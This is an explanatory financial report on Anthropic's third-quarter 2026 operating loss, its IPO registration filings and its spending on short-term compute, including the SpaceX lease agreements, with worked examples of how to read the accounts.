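# Anthropic's Operating Loss in the Third Quarter of 2026 and Its Short-Term Compute Spending

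## What did Anthropic's filing of November 2026 report?

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops AI models called Claude and sells access to them. On November 2, 2026, while preparing to go public, it published its results for July through September. Revenue was $16,956 million. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

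Anthropic blames the loss "primarily" on $5.0 billion of compute that it bought under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches its employees' gifts to charity. Compute is the computing capacity, mostly specialized chips in data centers, that a company uses to train AI models and run them for customers. Anthropic says that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable multi-year compute, which a company reserves for several years, usually by signing a contract well before the machines are available.

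The $5.0 billion is the full price of the short-term compute, including the extra Anthropic paid because the contracts were short, which the company describes only as significant. Together the two items total $7.0 billion, about twelve times the loss. Adding them back would not show what the quarter would have looked like otherwise, because without the short-term compute Anthropic would have had less to sell and less to train with. The word "primarily" also allows for other costs.

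### What Anthropic sells

Customers use Claude through Anthropic's own applications, an interface that lets other companies' software call the models, or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Most of the money comes from charging for usage, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text (a word or part of a word) that a model reads and writes. Anthropic charges more for writing than for reading. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile for investors, gives the prices per million tokens. Opus 5.5, a model for complex coding and professional work, costs $4 for reading and $20 for writing. Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 and $10, and Fable 5.1, for long and demanding projects, costs $10 and $50.

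Suppose a programmer asks Opus 5.5 to find and repair a fault in a large piece of software. The model works as an agent, which means it carries out many steps by itself. It opens files, runs tests, reads the results and tries again. If it reads 5 million tokens and writes 200,000, the bill is $24 ($20 for reading and $4 for writing), before any discount for text the model has already processed. A customer's spending can therefore grow a great deal without any new users, because people hand over longer jobs. Each token also uses some of Anthropic's compute.

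Usage fees brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Subscriptions brought in the other $6.9 billion, or 21%. Individuals pay $20 a month for the basic paid plan and $100 or $200 for plans with larger allowances. Businesses pay per seat, and large ones typically also pay for usage.

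Sacra counts more than 11,900 Anthropic customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September. Together they provided 74% of revenue in that period, and about 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of revenue in those nine months came from customers who were breaking its usage policy or commercial terms, and it may lose that revenue by enforcing its rules.

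Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* that this income "looks repeatable but not necessarily contractual". The accounts support his view. At the end of September, customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of revenue that Anthropic had yet to record, which is less than its revenue for the third quarter alone. Most customers can cut their usage whenever they like, while Anthropic has to arrange much of its computing capacity in advance.

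Computing capacity is by far Anthropic's largest cost. Compute and infrastructure expense, which covers both training and serving customers, was $9,863 million in the quarter, according to the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Amended* (2026). Staff cost $1,711 million, according to Dina's *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026). Compute expense therefore equaled 58% of revenue, and staff expense about 10%. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) puts total operating expenses at $17.5 billion, so compute made up about 56% of them. Computing and infrastructure also accounted for more than half of the $34.5 billion in expenses for the first nine months, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

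Compute is such a large expense because Anthropic needs chips to answer each request, to train the model long beforehand, to do research, and to run Claude for its own staff. The 58 cents is therefore a poor measure of how profitable an individual sale is. Sacra warns that the ratio of revenue to compute does not give a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what a company sold, because the compute expense includes spending unrelated to serving customers.

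### The registration statement and its amendments

The figures became public because American law requires a company to disclose them before selling shares to the public. The company must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, normally on Form S-1 for a first sale. The main part of the form is the prospectus, which describes the business, its risks, its accounts and the shares on offer. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that nobody may sell the shares until the statement takes effect, and another that no regulator has approved the shares or judged whether the prospectus is accurate. SEC staff review the document, but the company is responsible for the accuracy of its figures.

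Between the first filing and the sale, a company usually files revised versions, called amendments. Rijo says a first amendment is commonly filed to answer comments from SEC staff or to update the accounts. Companies also use amendments to fill in the terms of the sale, which they leave blank until they have a better idea of what investors will pay.

On June 1, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft filing, which let the SEC's staff begin their review before the public saw it. Anthropic released the public version on October 26 and said that it intended to list on the Nasdaq exchange under the symbol ANT (Anthropic, 2026). The accounts in that version ended at June 30 and included $16.3 billion of revenue for the first half of the year, as Franzen reported in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026). Neither the June announcement nor the public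 version gave the number of shares or their price.

In the October version, released almost four weeks after the third quarter ended, Anthropic gave the quarter's revenue only as 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024. Cape Fear Advisors used that ratio to estimate revenue of $16,942 million, which was $14 million below the true figure. A careful reader therefore already knew the quarter's revenue to within a small margin, and the news on November 2 was mostly about costs.

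On that day Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The amendment replaced the half-year accounts with accounts for the nine months to September 30, added the third quarter to the quarterly tables and rewrote management's discussion of the results. It still did not give the price or the number of shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 10, proposed a sale of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each.

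The SEC declared the statement effective on November 18. Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 a share that day and increased the number of shares to 980 million. Investors had known about the operating loss for 16 days by then, but paid $5 a share more than the top of the proposed range. Trading began on November 19, and the sale closed on November 20. Anthropic (2026) reported that its own share of the proceeds was about $91.6 billion before fees. It raised another $26.0 billion by selling non-voting shares privately to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Broadcom and Nvidia. The third-quarter results include none of this money because the quarter had ended seven weeks earlier.

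The third-quarter figures are unaudited, which is normal in a share sale. Outside auditors examine a company's annual accounts in full, but accounts for part of a year are usually based on the company's own books and get a lighter check at most. The figures could still change slightly when auditors examine the accounts for all of 2026.

### How to read the accounts

An income statement starts with a company's revenue and subtracts one group of costs after another. Each subtotal has its own name, and a company can show a large profit at one stage and a large loss at the next in the same quarter. The figures below, in millions of dollars, are for one quarter at an invented firm that sells AI translation.

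| Line | Amount |
| --- | ---: |
| Revenue | 100 |
| Compute and infrastructure | −60 |
| Staff pay in cash | −15 |
| Staff pay in shares | −10 |
| Matching of employees' donations (non-cash) | −12 |
| All other operating expenses | −8 |
| **Operating loss** | **−5** |
| Interest earned | +2 |
| Rise in the value of convertible notes | −20 |
| **Net loss** | **−23** |

The five expense lines add up to $105 million against revenue of $100 million, so the operating loss is $5 million. Operating income or loss is revenue minus operating expenses, before interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments. Anthropic's $567 million loss is an operating loss, the standard measure that comes closest to showing whether a business covers its running costs.

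Two of the expenses in the example used no cash. One is stock-based compensation, which is pay that employees receive in shares. The firm counts it as an expense because the shares have value and because issuing them reduces the existing owners' percentage of the company. The other is a donation-matching charge of the kind Anthropic recorded, which involved no cash payment in the quarter. Anthropic's own measure, adjusted operating income, adds back stock-based compensation and non-cash charitable contributions. For the translation firm, this turns an operating loss of $5 million into an adjusted operating income of $17 million (−5 + 10 + 12), although the business itself is unchanged.

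Whether the adjusted figure gives a fairer picture depends on its use. Someone judging whether the firm will run out of money has reason to leave out non-cash costs, but a shareholder has reason to count them, especially share-based pay, which recurs every quarter and which the firm would otherwise have to replace with salaries. EconoTimes notes that adjusted operating income is a "non-GAAP" measure, meaning it falls outside the standard American accounting rules. Each company chooses what to leave out, so adjusted figures may not be comparable between companies.

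Net income or net loss is what remains after interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments are applied to the operating result. In the example, nearly all of the net loss comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the firm becomes more valuable, so do the shares it has promised, and accounting rules require it to record the increase as a loss even though it has paid nothing. This is the main reason that Anthropic's net loss was far larger than its operating loss. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) likewise attributes most of the nine-month net loss to an accounting adjustment on financing agreements.

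Coverage of Anthropic often cites run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year and does not belong in an income statement. If a firm earned $10 million last month, its run rate is $120 million, whether or not it goes on to earn that much. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate reached $80 billion at the end of October, while its recorded third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is about $68 billion. The two figures are compatible because a fast-growing company earns more in its latest month than in the average month of the previous quarter. Comparing an $80 billion run rate with a single quarter's costs, however, would be a mistake.

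Anthropic reported about $895.4 billion in commitments, which are future payments promised under purchase contracts and leases. Nearly all of them are for compute and infrastructure. Most are not yet expenses, because a company generally records the cost of capacity over the period when it can use it, and these contracts run as late as 2045. The commitments still restrict what Anthropic can do later. EconoTimes notes that some of the long-term contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning that Anthropic may have to pay even for capacity it doesn't use.

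## How does the third quarter compare with earlier quarters?

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 ($16,956 million) was higher than in the first and second quarters combined ($16,286 million), but the company still made an operating loss, as it had in the first quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, called the second quarter the only profitable one among the results Anthropic had disclosed, and that remains true after the third quarter.

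The table gives amounts in millions of dollars. Italics mark figures derived from other published numbers, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| | Q3 2025 | Full year 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Revenue | 1,382 | 4,585 | 4,731 | 11,555 | 16,956 |
| Growth on previous quarter | *76%* | – | *132%* | 144% | 47% |
| Compute and infrastructure expense | *2,050* | 7,300 | *3,390* | *5,560* | 9,863 |
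| Compute as a share of revenue | *148%* | *159%* | *72%* | 48% | 58% |
| Operating result | – | – | *−1,667* | 974 | −567 |

### Where the derived figures come from

Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, despite a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It must therefore have lost $1,667 million in the first quarter (−693 − 974). The results for the three quarters add up to a loss of $1,260 million, which matches Sacra's nine-month figure.

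Compute expense was about $3,390 million in the first quarter, or 72% of that quarter's revenue. This estimate comes from Sacra's figures. Sacra reports compute and infrastructure expense of $18,808 million for the nine months. Subtracting the third quarter's $9,863 million leaves $8,945 million for the first half, in line with the $8.95 billion that Franzen reported in October. Sacra also puts second-quarter revenue, $11,555 million, at 2.08 times compute expense, so compute expense in that quarter was about $5,560 million. The rest of the first-half total belongs to the first quarter. Because Sacra rounded the 2.08, both quarterly estimates could be off by about $15 million.

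Two separate calculations give about $2.05 billion for compute expense in the third quarter of 2025. According to Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the amended filing, compute expense rose 382% over the following year, which implies about $2,046 million for the 2025 quarter. Subtracting Franzen's first-half figure for 2025 ($2.33 billion) from Sacra's nine-month figure ($4,381 million) gives $2,051 million.

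The full-year compute figure for 2025 has the weakest source in the table. It comes from a blog post, TradeIdea's *The Compute Trap Behind AI Growth* (2026), which says only that Anthropic "reportedly" spent $7.3 billion. The amount is plausible, though. Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, starts from $433 million in 2023. Quadrupling each year, spending would reach $6.9 billion in 2025.

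For 2025, this report has Anthropic's operating results only for the first half, when the company had an operating loss of $2,135 million on revenue of $1,163 million, or $1.84 for every dollar of revenue. In the first half of 2026, it lost about 4 cents per dollar. Its net loss for all of 2025 was $41,965 million, nine times that year's revenue. Convertible notes very probably account for most of that net loss, as they do in 2026, because a company with a compute bill of around $7 billion could hardly lose $42 billion from operations.

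### Compute as a share of revenue

Rijo puts Anthropic's compute spending at 251% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2025. The ratio fell to about 176% in the second quarter and 148% in the third, and was still around 143% in the fourth if the $7.3 billion figure for the full year is right. It then halved to 72% in the first quarter of 2026 and fell to 48% in the second.

The spring drop occurred because revenue grew faster than compute expense, which Anthropic had largely committed to in advance. Revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, 1,368% higher than a year earlier, while compute expense was 300% higher. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). On that schedule, Anthropic ordered much of its second-quarter capacity between October 2024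 and June 2025, when its revenue was still below $800 million a quarter and it could not have counted on growing so much.

Suppose a firm has contracted for $50 million of chips a quarter and sells $70 million of AI translation. If demand doubles and the chips have enough spare capacity, revenue rises to $140 million while compute still costs $50 million. Compute spending falls from 71% to 36% of revenue, although the firm has not become any better at translating. Once the chips are fully used, the firm has to rent extra capacity at the current market price to sell more.

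Anthropic had another reason to expect the ratio to fall, because most of its compute does not serve customers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that research and development took most of the first-half compute bill and that serving customers took an estimated share of less than a third. A third of the $8.9 billion bill is about $3 billion, so Anthropic spent at most about 18 cents on serving customers for each dollar of first-half revenue. Research spending depends on the company's training plans and does not automatically rise when customers buy more, so the same research costs become a smaller share of revenue when sales grow quickly.

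A low ratio can result from a shortage of compute. Franzen notes that Anthropic has in the past wanted more capacity than cloud providers were willing to supply. A company in that position spends less on compute than it would like, and may be turning away sales or delaying research. A shortage could explain some of the second quarter's apparent efficiency, although we can't tell from the accounts.

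Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute expense rose in the second quarter, then fell from $2.08 to $1.72 in the third. Between the first and second quarters, revenue rose by $6.8 billion and compute expense by about $2.2 billion, or 32 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and compute expense by about $4.3 billion, or 80 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. The more expensive short-term contracts made up about half of third-quarter compute expense.

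Dina reports that TechCrunch considered the dip in margins more likely temporary than lasting. The longer record gives that view some support. The third quarter's ratio, 58%, was lower than in any quarter of 2025 or in the first quarter of 2026. Over the year to September, revenue grew about twelvefold, while compute expense grew nearly fivefold.

The growth rates within the third quarter are less reassuring. By You's estimate, Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. Revenue grew more than ninefold in 2024, from $41 million to $386 million, and almost twelvefold in 2025, to $4,585 million, so the ratio of compute spending to revenue kept falling. In the third quarter, compute expense rose 77% and revenue rose more slowly. At those rates, compute expense would grow about tenfold in a year and revenue 4.6-fold. Even if compute spending returned to its usual fourfold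 growth, revenue growing 4.6-fold would bring the ratio down only slowly.

### How sharply growth slowed

Revenue grew 144% between the first and second quarters and 47% between the second and third. Percentage growth fell partly because the same increase in dollars is a smaller percentage of a larger base. To grow by 144% again, Anthropic would have needed revenue of $28.2 billion in the third quarter. But the larger base does not fully explain the fall, because the increase also shrank in dollars, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

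The slowdown looks less unusual when compared with the 2025 results. Anthropic's revenue was $2,545 million in the first nine months of that year and $4,585 million in all twelve, which leaves $2,040 million for the fourth quarter, 48% more than in the third. Revenue was therefore growing at almost exactly the same rate in the fourth quarter of 2025 as in the third quarter of 2026. Growth was unusually fast in the first two quarters of 2026, at 132% and then 144%.

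Growth within the third quarter may nevertheless have been slower than 47% suggests, because a quarterly rate compares three-month totals and so includes growth from late in the earlier quarter. Sacra puts Anthropic's run-rate revenue at $65 billion in July, or about $5.4 billion a month, compared with an average of $3.9 billion a month in the second quarter. If July did bring in $5.4 billion, August and September brought in about $5.8 billion each, so most of the increase in monthly revenue had already happened by July. This calculation is rough, since Sacra may have measured run-rate revenue slightly differently from recorded revenue.

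### What Anthropic says about the slowdown

According to the amended filing, as quoted by Nolan, higher usage raised revenue between the second and third quarters, but about $600 million of "price reductions introduced as part of new model versions and contractual discounts" partly offset the gain. Anthropic charged less for a new version of Claude than for the one it replaced, and some customers had discounts written into their contracts.

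Without the price cuts and discounts, which reduced revenue by $600 million, third-quarter revenue would have been $17.6 billion and growth would have been 52%. They therefore account for about 5 of the 97 percentage points by which growth fell. They are equivalent to a price cut of about 3.4% on everything Anthropic sold in the quarter. Even without them, revenue would have increased by $6.0 billion, less than the second quarter's increase of $6.8 billion.

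The true effect on revenue may be smaller still, because a calculation of this kind normally applies the old prices to actual usage. Some customers presumably used Claude more because it had become cheaper, and Anthropic would have lost part of that usage if it had kept prices up.

Most of the slowdown must therefore have come from usage and subscriptions, which still grew, but more slowly than in the spring. Anthropic had warned investors in October, in its first public filing, that growth would slow at some point: "We do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates" (quoted in IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue*, 2026). Companies that have just grown by 1,300% in a year routinely include such a warning, and it doesn't explain why growth slowed between July and September.

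### What commentators infer

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) gives the fullest list of possible reasons. It was written on October 28, before the amendment, and relied on a Bloomberg report that put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and growth at 45%. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic went through a period when its models were weaker relative to its rivals'. Users disliked three successive releases (Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5), while OpenAI's Astra impressed people. He also mentions problems with how Anthropic's Fable model retains customers' data, and claims by others that demand is seasonally weak in the third quarter. Prediction market prices implied that the revenue news lowered Anthropic's value by only about 4%, and Mowshowitz thinks this was because traders already knew about the weak period.

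Of these reasons, competition has the most outside evidence. Sacra says companies often use both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and move work between them as new releases change which is better at a given task. It also calls OpenAI's price cuts for developers aggressive. On OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens processed in the week ending August 18, and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. OpenRouter cautions that token counts do not translate directly into spending, and a cheap model can process many tokens for little money. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may also help explain Anthropic's $600 million, but she infers this rather than quoting it from the filing.

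Deutscher points out that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon outperforms Claude Opus 5.5 on several benchmarks. Google released its model in late October, about four weeks after the third quarter ended, so it could affect results for the fourth quarter but not the third.

Anthropic discusses data retention in its registration statement, as Mowshowitz notes. A business that forbids its suppliers to keep its documents might well avoid a model for that reason, but Mowshowitz is inferring that this slowed sales in the third quarter.

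Seasonal demand is easier to check, at least roughly. If customers use Claude less in the summer, growth should have dipped in the third quarter of 2025 and recovered in the autumn. Instead, it was 76% in that quarter and 48% in the next. However, one earlier summer is weak evidence, and the rapid increase in Anthropic's customers in 2025 could easily have hidden a seasonal lull.

According to Sacra's figures, customers outside the top five brought in 79% of revenue in the third quarter, which leaves 21% for the top five, compared with about 25% over the first nine months. The top five's share must therefore have been about 29% in the first half. If it was the same in both of those quarters, revenue from the largest customers rose only about 6% from the second quarter to the third, while revenue from everyone else rose about 64%. The 6% is a rough estimate, because the percentages are rounded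 and the even split is an assumption, but it suggests that a few very large buyers contributed substantially to the slowdown. They may have moved work to rival models, cut waste, or finished a rapid expansion in the spring.

Deutscher reports that Anthropic bought hardware at a premium in the third quarter because demand for computing capacity was higher than expected. This is some evidence against the idea that customers were leaving, since a company with falling demand would have had little reason to buy at a premium. But research used most of Anthropic's compute in the first half of the year, so the purchases may reflect its training plans as much as its sales.

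Mowshowitz expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Sacra's run-rate estimate of $80 billion for the end of October implies sales of about $6.7 billion a month, up from about $5.8 billion a month in August and September. If sales stayed at that level through December, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $20 billion, 18% more than in the third quarter. Anthropic would need about $24.9 billion in revenue to match the third quarter's 47% growth.

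## What is short-term compute, and why did Anthropic buy $5 billion of it?

Short-term compute is computing capacity that a company rents for a matter of months, usually because it needs more than it had reserved. AI companies get most of their capacity through slower, cheaper arrangements made in advance.

### How an AI company gets its capacity

The company estimates how many chips it will need from how much it expects customers to use its models a year or two ahead, how much computation each request will take, and how many new models it wants to train. If it orders too few chips, it can't serve everyone who wants to pay, and if it orders too many, it may have to pay for chips it has no use for.

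Next it signs contracts for chips, buildings with enough cooling, and electricity, all of which a data center needs before it can run. People in the industry often describe computing capacity by the power it draws. One gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) is about what a large nuclear reactor produces. A company can leave the arrangements to a cloud provider such as Amazon, or it can lease a building and get the chips separately.

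The table compares four agreements that Anthropic made in 2026. The details of the Google and Broadcom agreement come from the investment firm InterCapital. The rest come from three Cape Fear Advisors articles: *SpaceX, Adding It Up* for the AMD agreement, *Anthropic, Adding It Up* for the TeraWulf lease, and *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) for the SpaceX figures.

| Supplier | Became public | Capacity | Delivery |
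| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google and Broadcom | April 2026 | about 3.5 gigawatts | 2027 to 2031 |
| AMD | July 2026 | up to 2 gigawatts | first gigawatt in the first half of 2027 |
| TeraWulf | July 2026 | about 401 megawatts | 2027 and 2028 |
| SpaceX | May 2026 | more than 300 megawatts | from May 2026 |

SpaceX could deliver compute immediately because its chips were already running. A company that is short of compute has to look for capacity that is already running, because anything it orders from scratch will arrive too late.

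Anthropic was very likely to run short of compute in the summer of 2026. It usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it would have ordered most of its third-quarter capacity between January and September 2025. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly seven times its revenue in those nine months.

### Why short commitments cost more

Suppose a supplier spends $240 million on chips that will last four years. If one customer rents them for all four years, the supplier must charge $5 million a month to recover its money (leaving aside power, staff and profit). If each customer stays for only six months and the supplier needs a month to find the next one, the chips earn rent for six months out of every seven, so the supplier must charge about $5.8 million a month.

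Chips also lose value as better ones appear. If the supplier expects to get only $3 million a month in the last two years, it has to charge $7 million in the first two. A customer who signs for all four years takes on both risks and gets a lower price in return.

Scarcity can push the price well above these costs. Suppliers know that a company that needs chips this month has far fewer alternatives than one planning two years ahead, which can compare offers and turn down bad ones.

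In SpaceX's case, scarcity probably matters more than the risk of idle chips. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote in May that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's". SpaceX also told SEC staff that it could easily find other customers for the capacity because of the general shortage, so it can't have worried much about empty data centers. A seller who insists on the right to take its chips back would normally have to accept a lower price, because the buyer's supply is less secure. If Anthropic still paid SpaceX significantly more than it pays under multi-year contracts, the most likely reason is that it had few other places to get compute.

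The type of chip may also explain part of the difference. Anthropic relies mostly on cheaper chips from its investors Google and Amazon, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is about to become the first profitable AI lab*, while SpaceX rents out Nvidia chips. Anthropic says it is comparing short-term compute with "comparable" multi-year compute, but chips that do comparable work can have quite different prices.

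### How large is the premium?

Anthropic gives no number for the premium, and prices from 2026 aren't enough to determine it. SpaceX has disclosed enough about two of its contracts to work out a price per chip. Anthropic initially agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips most widely used for AI), or about $3,850 per GPU per month ($5.27 an hour). A month later, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs, or about $8,360 per GPU per month ($11.46 an hour).

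Google's price is more than twice Anthropic's. The length of the commitment explains little of the gap, because either side can end either contract at 90 days' notice after an initial period. The chips may explain more. Anthropic's included older H100 and H200 models as well as newer GB200s, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Cape Fear Advisors infers from the delivery deadline that SpaceX had yet to install Google's chips, so those may well have been newer and faster.

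A proper measure of the premium would compare prices for the same chip, at the same time, under short and long contracts. Anthropic's large multi-year contracts don't help much. InterCapital reports that Anthropic has promised Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts, but Amazon will supply its own Trainium chips, and the total doesn't show how much capacity Anthropic will have in any given year. All of these figures are consistent with a premium of either 20% or 100%.

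### Signs of a shortage

By the spring of 2026, demand for Claude sometimes exceeded what Anthropic could supply. The Decoder, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says that Anthropic limited how much some users could use the service. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told a developer conference that growth had been "too hard to handle" and that he hoped for "some more normal numbers", according to Quartz.

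Anthropic's use of its new capacity is better evidence of a shortage than its chief executive's complaints of too much demand. A chief executive has a reason to make such complaints shortly before selling shares. As soon as Anthropic had access to SpaceX's chips in May, it raised the usage limits for Claude Code, its programming tool, and for developers who use the Opus models, citing the SpaceX deal as the reason (The Next Web, *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*). If Anthropic had already had spare chips, it could have raised the limits earlier. The Deep Dive reports that the capacity was to go mainly toward inference for Claude subscribers, which means running finished models to answer their requests.

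Anthropic couldn't count on its usual suppliers for more compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply Anthropic, but they also develop their own AI products. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs", according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

Google rented 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX even though it designs AI chips and runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, which suggests that the warning was realistic. Google probably had little capacity to spare for Anthropic at short notice.

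The evidence of a shortage is thinner for July through September, the quarter of the loss. Anthropic kept enlarging its agreements with SpaceX into October, which fits Deutscher's report of unexpectedly high demand. But it also cut some prices during the quarter. A company that can't serve its existing customers would normally avoid doing that, unless its new models needed less computation per request. The shortage may have eased for paying customers by then.

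### The agreements with SpaceX

SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, also has an AI business that makes Grok, a competitor to Claude. Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with about 220,000 GPUs, was built in 2024 to train Grok. By May 2026 SpaceX had moved its training to the newer Colossus 2, and Grok had too few users to fill the older site. Fortune (2026) quotes an estimate that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on track for more than $40 billion. SpaceX told investors that the deal was a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity".

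Musk had spent two years publicly calling Anthropic "Misanthropic", according to The Next Web, which made the companies unlikely partners. But his company had more chips than its users needed, and Anthropic didn't have enough to serve its own.

The terms changed several times over the next five months:

| Terms as described in | Monthly payment | Maximum total | Right to leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
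| SpaceX's prospectus, May 20 | $1.25 billion | about $45 billion | 90 days' notice |
| SpaceX's amended prospectus, June 1 | $1.25 billion | about $45 billion | 90 days' notice after the first three months |
| Anthropic's confidential draft, late September | – | $84.5 billion | 90 days' notice for most of the agreements |
| Anthropic's public filing, October 26 | about $3.1 billion once all capacity arrives | $120.5 billion | 90 days' notice after January or March 2027 |

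According to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in the first two months, and either party could end the agreements "upon 90 days' notice". Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) added up three years of payments, and many readers took the total as a firm commitment.

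Musk disputed that reading a week later. He called the deal a 180-day lease that either side could cancel with 90 days' notice "thereafter". Malik (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* that SpaceX then amended its prospectus to add the initial three-month period.

The two descriptions don't quite agree. Taken literally, Musk's version would bind both companies for about 270 days. The prospectus terms, three months plus 90 days' notice, add up to about 180 days, so Musk may have been describing them loosely. The prospectus is the better guide because a company is legally responsible for what it tells investors there.

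SpaceX and Anthropic have both described the exit right in their filings. Because of it, Anthropic may have to pay much less than the headline totals. On the June terms, either company could have ended the agreement after about six months, when Anthropic would have paid at most $7.5 billion of the $45 billion.

The same holds for the October terms. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic could leave one agreement by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May. Even if Anthropic paid the full $3.1 billion a month for the eight months from October through May, it would spend $24.8 billion, about a fifth of the $120.5 billion maximum.

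SpaceX has the same right to leave, which is a risk for Anthropic because it depends on the chips to fill the gap until other capacity arrives. Musk promised that SpaceX "won't leave them hanging" but also said that it might need the compute back. Under the June terms, Anthropic could have lost the chips as early as November 2026, long before the AMD or TeraWulf capacity was due. Anthropic committed more money to get the October terms, which protect its access until the spring of 2027, around the time AMD's first gigawatt should arrive.

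The monthly payment will be about two and a half times the original one. The reported October terms don't include the number of GPUs, so it isn't clear how much of the increase comes from more chips and how much from a higher price per chip. Musk had said in June that SpaceX might renew the deal at a lower, equal or higher price. Anthropic probably enlarged the deal in stages, because the total in the September draft was almost exactly halfway between the first figure and the last, according to a Reuters report relayed in 龙's *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*. On November 10, Anthropic still expected all the capacity to arrive in December, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026).

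The arrangement may grow again. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026) reports that Musk said Anthropic could seek another 10 gigawatts, more than thirty times the capacity it first took at Colossus 1. He was describing a possible request, not a signed contract.

### Who received the $5.0 billion?

Anthropic attributes the $5.0 billion to "compute under short-term commitments". In the full sentence, which Rijo quotes, Anthropic doesn't name any supplier or say how long a short-term commitment can last. Nolan doesn't either in her report on the filing, so the exact make-up of the $5.0 billion is not known.

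The SpaceX agreements are the obvious candidate, but they are hard to classify because they run into 2029, yet either side can end them within months. American accounting rules treat a lease as short-term if it lasts no more than 12 months. When both sides can leave without a significant penalty, only the time before one of them could leave counts toward that limit. On the June terms, that was about six months. Anthropic may be using "short-term commitments" in a looser sense, but under these rules an agreement with an end date in 2029 could qualify.

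SpaceX's accounts provide stronger evidence. In the third quarter, a customer identified only as Customer B accounted for about $5.03 billion, or 34.5%, of SpaceX's $14.575 billion in revenue. Bloomberg reported on October 29 that Customer B is Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors considers the report sound but points out that no SpaceX filing since June has named Anthropic.

The size of the payments makes the report plausible. SpaceX's AI revenue in the quarter was $7.6 billion (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*), so if Customer B bought only compute, it provided about two-thirds of that revenue. Google, SpaceX's other large compute customer, didn't have to start paying its full fee until October.

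Customer B's $5.03 billion is almost the same as Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-term compute, and this is probably not a coincidence. If Customer B is Anthropic and none of its SpaceX spending counts as short-term, then Anthropic spent $5.03 billion with SpaceX and another $5.0 billion on short-term compute from other suppliers. The total, $10.03 billion, is more than Anthropic's entire compute expense for the quarter ($9.86 billion), and it leaves nothing for Amazon, Google or Microsoft. So if Customer B is Anthropic, at least part of the SpaceX bill must be in the $5.0 billion.

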